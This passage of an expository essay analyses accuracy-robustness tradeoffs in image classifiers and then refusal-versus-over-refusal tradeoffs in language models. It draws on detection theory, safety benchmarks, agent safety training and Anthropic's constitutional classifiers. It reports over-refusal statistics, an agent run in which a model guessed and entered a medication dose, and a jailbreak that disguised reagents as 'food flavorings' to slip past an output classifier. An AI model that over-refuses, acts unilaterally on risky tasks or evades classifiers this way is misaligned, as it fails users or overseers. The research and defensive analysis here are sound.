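No dataset can satisfy the assumptions of both theorems. In the constructed data, the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label, and the other features are normally distributed, so they have no largest or smallest value. Either label can therefore produce almost any example, which means the classes overlap and the distance between them is zero. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires a distance above 2ε. Which condition images satisfy is still disputed.

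The measurements are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and measured them in the same way. With 10,000 independent weak features, any two examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because random examples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. The test requires a difference of only 0.12, so the sample would pass by a factor of more than 30, even though the classes overlap and the cap of 19% holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that their theorem concerns the complete classes while their measurements cover only the images collected.

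Human vision is a second kind of evidence, because people seem to recognise images accurately despite small changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10. The team's best network had a robust accuracy of 73.7%. They showed three of their own members and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. Assuming the three people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%.

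Most of the missing 10% comes from attacks that changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category. A change of 0.031 per pixel can therefore turn a picture of one thing into a recognisable picture of another, even though the nearest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart. Without the 727 images, the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The attacks were aimed at the network, so neither figure measures how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

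This gives a plausible limit of about 90% on this test, because some of the allowed disturbances change the true answer. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses the overlap between classes to estimate a much lower limit, between 67% and 75% on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The CIFAR-10 estimate assumes attacks of only 2/255. Networks have since reached 75% robust accuracy against standard attacks four times that size, so the estimate looks too low unless those attacks miss many of the networks' weaknesses.

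### A good classifier that nobody can learn

Even if a perfect classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a learner has only a sample of them.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed data that make the difference extreme. Suppose the learner has 50,000 examples, each with one tiny feature and 22 large features that are +1 or −1 at random. A fixed table assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million patterns of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature equals the label.

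- A classifier that knows the table has 100% robust accuracy, because small changes cannot alter the pattern.
- A classifier that reads the tiny feature has 100% ordinary accuracy and is trivial to learn.
- An adversary can erase the tiny feature, so a robust learner has to know the table. Its 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the patterns, and if every table is equally likely, it can only guess the rest. Its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, whatever algorithm it uses.

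This limit applies to learners with 50,000 examples and disappears when there are enough examples to fill in the table. It has the same form as Kalai and Vempala's lower bound for facts that appear once in the training text, where the learner also lacks data about a table with no pattern.

Photographs seem to share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into components by how much they vary from image to image. Removing the 512 most variable components left about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest classified about 85% of images correctly. A small adversarial perturbation can easily overwrite such a faint signal. A dataset with only the 16 most variable components and the faint ones gave 86% ordinary accuracy but 35% robust accuracy.

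The networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments also generalized poorly, as one would expect from a learning problem. Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on the CIFAR-10 training images but 43.5% on new ones. The network could therefore represent a robust solution for the images it had seen.

Robustness need not reduce accuracy much where classes do overlap, either. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers of any shape and data whose class probabilities change steadily across the boundary. They prove that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε of the best ordinary one, or of order ε if the boundary is smooth. The constant in this bound on distance depends on the data. The bound also holds for classifiers learned from samples,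 but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. If it grows as (1/ε)^(2d), which their proof allows, ε = 0.1 requires about a million examples for three features and 10²⁰ for ten.

### Robust models compared with ordinary ones

Until recently, it was hard to see how large the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models is in practice, because papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary network of the same design achieves. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides ordinary models for comparison with all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of strong attacks. It subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary model from each robust model's accuracy on unattacked images. The ordinary models used for comparison include the best on record, the best from the year the robust model appeared, and one with the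 same architecture.

| Test | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to a matched architecture | Same, exact matches only | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel changed by up to 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length of the change up to 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), up to 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 | 29.5 |
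| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost by making a model robust and differences in design, so the matched columns are more informative. Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 models, used a related architecture for another 94, and had no match for two.

He concludes that the gap has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 30 points behind the best ordinary model in 2020 and 13.7 points behind in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the average gap changed unevenly, from 6.4 points in 2018 to 14.9 in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024.

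Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean attack and by 0.39 on ImageNet. His text also gives a third, 0.17 points ahead on CIFAR-10. These exceptions are weak evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 baselines are only approximate matches. The ImageNet match is exact, but its baseline was trained with the architecture's original recipe, and a better one exists.

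The comparison may also understate the accuracy lost to robustness in some cases, because about a quarter of the robust models in the first and third rows trained on extra data and their ordinary counterparts may not have. The gap is also only a correlation among robust models from 2018 to 2024.

Some entries on RobustBench already fall well off the usual line between ordinary and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the leading single network has 75.2% ordinary accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 83.1% and 41.8%, a gain of about eight points in ordinary accuracy and a loss of less than one point in robust accuracy.

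### Data, compute, size and training method

No change in training could remove the gap if it came from overlap between classes. But if it comes from learning, more data or better methods should raise standard and robust accuracy together, and in recent experiments they did.

Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points to the robust accuracy they could guarantee, with total compute held constant. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), added artificial images from a generative model. Training with nine generated images for every original one, instead of the originals alone, raised a network's ordinary accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and its robust accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8%.

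Wu and colleagues then used a larger network and trained it for longer. The robust accuracies here are measured against the leaderboard's stronger set of attacks.

| Network and training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, 2,000 passes | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger network, 2,000 passes | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base network, 6,000 passes | 94.92% | 72.52% |
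| Larger network, 10,000 passes | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last network's ordinary accuracy is within a quarter of a point of 96%, the median for the matched architectures in *VanillaBench*, but still 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model. A tradeoff does appear when the network and data stay fixed. Raising the training method's weight on robustness from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both.

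Improving robustness through scaling alone takes an enormous amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and estimated that matching human robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Their curves level off near 90%, close to the human estimate. The projection assumes 2024 methods, so it is weak evidence about what a better method would need.

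Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a classifier to bring its internal representations closer to those of an image generator. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 92.44% to 93.17%, and so did robust accuracy, from 67.31% to 67.86%.

Whether training data or model size matters more depends on the disturbances. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models against visible changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13. Models trained on carefully selected images often did better than models trained on far more unselected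 ones. Prach and Lampert studied small worst-case changes and found that data was the main factor, with no sign that their networks were too small.

More computation at inference can also improve robustness, but only for a model that is already fairly robust. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about images, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. Their score measures how far the attacker remained from forcing a chosen reply, so higher is safer. After 100 steps of the attack, the instruction raised the score from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model and lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for the least robust.

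### Reading the 2018 theorem as a law about images

Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues as having shown that the tradeoff "is inherent" and not merely a result of poor training. They showed this for a distribution they constructed. Extending the result to photographs would require showing that photographs have the same structure, with a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong and better signals that a small attack can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the tradeoff "may" be inherent in general, and offered their example as one possible explanation of what happens in practice.

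The example also fits the practical results poorly. Its best robust classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, while Wu and colleagues' best network loses 21 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Even if the example correctly explained the network's shortfall in ordinary accuracy, it would not explain this drop, which is most of the problem.

Morris and colleagues make the opposite mistake by describing the 2018 result as limited to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The cap of 19δ holds for every classifier. Only a separate theorem in the same paper, about what adversarial training achieves, is limited to linear ones. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) correctly describes the conflict as one that can arise "under certain data distributions".

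The same check applies to newer theorems. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports an inherent tradeoff between accuracy and robustness for models that learn a new task from examples in their input, and this tradeoff persists with unlimited data. The data are again synthetic, with each class normally distributed around a centre. Such classes always overlap, so they too fail the separation condition of Yang and colleagues.

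## Test the tradeoff on trained language models: refusing and complying

A chatbot that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too. As with the accuracy gap in image classifiers, the pattern might come from a limit on every model or only from how developers have trained models so far. Detection theory includes a proven limit for one part of the problem.

### A detector with a threshold

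Suppose a system gives every request a suspicion score and refuses the request if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread but a higher average. The separation is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.

Refusing only 5% of harmless requests requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above their average score. About 64% of harmful requests score above this threshold if the separation is 2, and about 91% do if it is 3.

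| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests caught, separation 2 | Harmful requests caught, separation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 20% | 88% | 98% |

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Only a larger separation lets the detector catch more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. With a separation of zero, the detector refuses the same percentage of harmless requests as harmful ones. The email assistant that receives identical text from its owner and from strangers has a separation of zero.

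### The best detector for given information

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which detector is best when an observation comes from one of two known distributions. For refusals, the best rule ranks texts by their probability among harmful requests divided by their probability among harmless ones, then refuses the highest-ranked texts until it reaches the limit on false refusals. No other rule with as few false refusals catches more harmful requests.

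Suppose a detector can tell apart only three kinds of wording, and it receives 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests.

| Wording | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| C | 950 | 200 | 0.2 |

Refusing only A gives 1% false refusals and catches 50% of the harmful requests. Refusing both A and B gives 5% false refusals and catches 80%. No rule that uses only the wording can catch more with 5% false refusals.

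The proof compares the ratio rule, with cutoff k, to any rival that makes no more false refusals. The harmful share is more than k times the harmless share among the texts that only the ratio rule refuses, and at most k times among the texts that only the rival refuses. Because the rival makes no more false refusals, its extra texts contain no more harmless requests than the ratio rule's extra texts. The two bounds then imply that they contain no more harmful requests.

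The lemma covers every detector, including a neural network of any size, because any detector is a rule for deciding which texts to refuse. In the checklist's terms, the lemma proves a frontier that one rule reaches exactly. But it assumes that the distributions of requests and the information the detector receives are fixed.

More information moves the frontier. If the detector can also read the earlier conversation, it can split wording B into a suspicious part, with 5 harmless and 280 harmful requests, and a reassuring part, with 35 harmless and 20 harmful. Refusing A and the suspicious part of B gives 1.5% false refusals and catches 78% of harmful requests. Without the conversation, the best rule with the same false refusal rate refuses A and a random eighth of B, and catches 54%.

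Attackers move the frontier the other way by rewording harmful requests to look harmless. If this cuts the separation from 3 to 2, a detector that still refuses 5% of harmless requests catches 64% of harmful ones instead of 91%.

A trained model can also fall well short of the frontier, for example by reacting to wording that has nothing to do with harm. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on borderline but harmless requests and paraphrases of them. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. They also measured how differently each model treated a refused prompt and similar prompts it accepted. On that measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Reactions to irrelevant wording act like noise in the suspicion score. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would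 lower a separation of 2 to 1.4, so a detector with 5% false refusals would catch 41% of harmful requests instead of 64%. Training that removed the noise would let the model catch more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

Nobody knows how probable each possible text is among harmful and harmless requests, so nobody can calculate the frontier for a chatbot. Researchers instead measure many models and look for a pattern.

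### Correlations across models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a strong tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked risky. The researchers kept the 80,000 rewritten requests that a majority of three other models judged safe. The main comparison tested 32 models on about 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three leading models, and on 600 harmful requests.

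The rank correlation between refusing harmful and refusing harmless prompts was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Cui and colleagues concluded that most models trade one failure for the other. But in their data, the GPT-4 models were much safer than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo they tested and refused about as few of the hard harmless prompts. That version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts and only 62% of the harmful ones, while the GPT-4 models refused between 7% and 13% of the hard harmless prompts.

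In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that it answers harmfully. Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both, with 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance. Llama-3-8B had 11.1% over-refusal and 0.3% harmful compliance, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had 0.3% and 29.7%. Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that the two failures are effectively independent.

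The contrast between 0.89 and −0.03 is smaller than it looks, for several reasons:

- **One unusual model.** Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of harmful ones harmfully. Without it, the correlation across the other 20 models is −0.40, which points towards a tradeoff.
- **The statistic.** The figure of −0.03 is an ordinary correlation, which one extreme value can dominate. The rank correlation for the same 21 models is −0.31. The sign is negative because harmful compliance is the reverse of safety, so this is a weaker version of the pattern in OR-Bench.
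- **The prompts.** The narrow error margins in the 2026 audit imply that it used all of OR-Bench's roughly 80,000 harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of these, but 69.3% of the 1,000 hard ones in the original study.
- **The judges.** Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label every answer. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). Errors in labelling pull a correlation towards zero.

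Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) also found a strong link between safety and over-refusal in *SSP-Bench*, a newer test of 24 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The rank correlation was 0.84. They generated new prompts, basing the harmful ones on documented incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia pages, and favoured prompts on which models disagreed. They attribute the correlation to surface features that harmful and harmless prompts share, which current training methods fail to separate.

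A strong correlation still leaves room for large differences between models.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Claude 3.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were equally safe, but Claude 3.5 refused about two and a half times as many harmless prompts. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were safer than Phi-4 and refused fewer harmless prompts. Of the 14 models with both scores in the study's main tables, eight are worse on both than some other model in the group. Those eight could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, at least on these prompts.

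A model can be among the best on both measures and still be a poor assistant, because the compliance score counts any substantive answer, including a bad one. Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, handled 93.8% of harmful prompts safely and answered 96.3% of harmless ones, and none of the other 13 models beat it on both. But more than half of its answers to factual questions in the same study were wrong.

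### Why the sign of a correlation proves little

Suppose three detectors have separations of 1, 2 and 3, and each has its threshold halfway between the two averages. They wrongly refuse 31%, 16% and 7% of harmless requests and miss the same percentages of harmful ones. The detectors that refuse fewer harmless requests also miss fewer harmful ones, even though moving any one detector's threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. If the three instead had the same separation and different thresholds, a detector that refused fewer harmless requests would always miss more harmful ones.

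A correlation across models therefore depends on whether their developers differed mainly in the strength or the quality of their safety training. Weak models such as Airavata-7B add variation in quality, while models from developers of similar skill but different caution add variation in strength. To find out whether one method imposes a tradeoff, a researcher has to vary that method and hold the rest fixed.

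### One training method for agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) does this for agents that use tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks in which one language model acts, a second simulates the tools and a third scores the result for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without saying how much larger. In one recorded run, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it.

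Plaut collected 3,888 runs from 27 model setups and used them to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. He used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two responses to the same task more likely. He trained some models on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of both scores. He then tested each model on tasks it had not seen, using a different judge from the one that had scored the training data.

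Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness and found that as one rose, the other fell, roughly along a straight line (R² = 0.77). Training on helpfulness after safety preserved 84% of the safety gain, while training on safety after helpfulness removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. Models trained on both at once fell on the same line.

The tasks do not force this tradeoff. Across the training runs, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). With one judge, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and 1.39. In Plaut's list of typical scores, an agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts earns 3 on both measures. Such an agent has more information than the request contains, so a frontier for detectors that see only the request does not limit it.

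The way Plaut built the joint training set may explain part of the result. He kept a pair of responses only if their average scores differed by at least 2. An agent that investigates and then acts averages 3, while one that rushes ahead typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 to 2. These differ by at most 1.5, so the set would usually leave out comparisons between the best behaviour and the most common mistake. It would also leave out comparisons between the best behaviour and a flat refusal, which averages 1.5. Plaut notes that the joint set was much smaller than the others and that this may have hurt the results. He also tested only one training method on one benchmark. The line he found describes that setup, and an easy next experiment would be to lower the minimum score gap for the joint set.

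### Truthfulness against refusal

Training or editing a model for one purpose can accidentally change which requests it refuses. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for this side effect in methods that reduce hallucination. They trained a small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct that pushed it towards false answers, then applied the add-on in reverse to make the model more truthful. The table gives the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite false answers, and the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench list that it answered unsafely.

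| Strength of the push towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

At the greatest strength, the model gained about 12 points of accuracy but gave unsafe answers to about three quarters of the harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text. Some of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed to refusals. When the researchers disabled the refusal function of 20 such heads, unsafe answers rose sharply.

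This explanation suggests a remedy, because two functions that share components can still use different directions within them. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the directions that carry refusal, then trained the model on harmless common-sense questions while removing any change along those directions from each update.

| Model | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Unsafe answers on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
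| Before this training | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard training | 76.4% | 2.9% |
| Training that protects refusal | 75.1% | 0.6% |

The protected model kept most of the accuracy gain and refused about as reliably as before. It also scored slightly higher on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 36.5% against 34.8%. This shows that a model can learn more without losing its refusals. It doesn't show that the steep tradeoff in the first table is avoidable, because the remedy changed ordinary training and not the push towards truth in that table.

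Changing the method also worked for steering vectors. On Qwen2.5-7B, a standard refusal vector cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless prompts fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. *OPIUM* (2026) describes a vector optimised both to refuse harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones, which lowered harmful compliance to 27.5% and raised full answers to 61.3%. Both rates are better than the original model's, although the standard vector reduced harmful compliance much more. Each gain is only about 16 prompts out of some 320, so a larger test could overturn them.

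### Detectors that see more

Neyman and Pearson's lemma gives developers a reason to look for more information, and Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse are an example. The attacks they must stop include jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed two detectors around the model, one to read the user's input and one to read the answer as the model wrote it. They trained both on examples that a language model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

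An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by hired testers but refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the detectors. Refusals of users' ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

Detectors that read the input and the answer separately missed some attacks. For example, a user could tell the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" so that the answer alone looked harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a detector that reads both together, which more than halved successful attacks but raised computation by 50%.

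To offset this loss, the company added a first stage that takes little compute, reads the model's internal states, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger detector. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. With a separation of 3, for example, a first stage that flags 10% of harmless exchanges catches 96% of harmful ones, so the stronger detector has to read only about a tenth of the harmless traffic.

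The strong detector also uses the internal states, which Anthropic found to contain information that the text alone does not. In the normal model, two signals that each have a separation of 2 and make independent errors combine into one with a separation of 2.8. At 5% false refusals, combining them raises the catch rate from 64% to 88%.

| Measure | First system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | +0.38% | 0.05% |
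| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks that testers found | 1 | 0 |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a domain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the later system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Robustness, helpfulness and cost all improved. A conservation law over these three measures would rule this out.

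The comparison is imperfect because the two refusal figures come from different models and different months of traffic, and the groups of testers also differed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the later system, corrects for the size of each test campaign by counting serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but campaigns differ in other ways too. The detectors also cover a narrow group of subjects, where harmful and harmless requests may be easier to tell apart than in areas such as politics or hate speech.

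### A protocol for testing a tradeoff

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to test whether a tradeoff comes from the designs tried so far.

1. **Fix the requests first.** Choose the harmless prompts, the harmful prompts and the attacker's budget before running any model, and use the same ones throughout. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that prompts near the boundary between refusing and answering greatly raised refusal rates. The rates of Llama 2 models rose sharply, while DeepSeek-R1's were more stable, so the choice of prompts can change the comparison between models as well as the level.
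2. **Score each failure separately.** Deniz and colleagues found that one public safety score averaged seven tests of refusal with two tests for harmful language in the answers. Its ranking of models had no relation to their ranking on new harmful prompts (a rank correlation of −0.02). The average of the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67. Use at least two judges for harmful answers, and have people check the cases where they disagree.
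3. **Vary the strength of each method and draw its whole curve.** Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 points more harmful prompts and 55 points more harmless ones. The same instruction gave Mistral Large about 20 points more harmful refusals for only 10 points more harmless ones. One point per model would hide this difference.
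4. **Vary the method too.** Change the training data, the objective, the order of training and the information the system receives. Plaut's line and the steep table for truthfulness each come from varying the strength or order of one method.
5. **Look for one system that is better on both measures.** The difference has to exceed chance. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 4% one reliably takes about 6,700 prompts per system, unless the tester compares the systems prompt by prompt.
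6. **Follow the frontier over time.** Run each new system on the old prompts, and add new prompts of the same kind in case developers have trained on the old ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), no model had both a harmful-compliance score below 15% and an over-refusal score below 2%. An empty corner in one year's results is a target for the next year's models. Only repeated failure to fill it, across many different methods, would be evidence of a limit.
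7. **Record what else changed.** Computation, delay, the quality of answers and the number of questions to the user can all absorb a cost that the two main measures miss.

If a system passes step 5, its rival's results were not the best possible on those prompts. This does not rule out every tradeoff, because the better system will have its own frontier.

### What no such test can show

Failing to find a better system does not prove that none can exist, because a proof must also cover systems nobody has built. The product rule that Even-Dar and colleagues studied held for all the usual algorithms but failed for a simple one outside their class.

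A finite number of tests also cannot rule out failures that are rare or that nobody has thought to provoke. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and a new kind of attack can have a different rate. Su and colleagues' theorem on eliciting unwanted outputs concerns the possibility of such failures.

Benchmarks of this kind also leave out identical requests sent with different intentions, where some error is unavoidable. They label each prompt either harmful or harmless, so a detector that knew all the labels would make no mistakes. Neyman and Pearson's frontier for the benchmark therefore has no errors, and any shortfall comes from the model. In real use, a worried parent and a poisoner can both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A system that sees only the question must treat them alike, as the email assistant does. The minimum error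 rate depends on how often people with different intentions send the same words. Researchers cannot measure this from request logs, because the logs do not record intentions.
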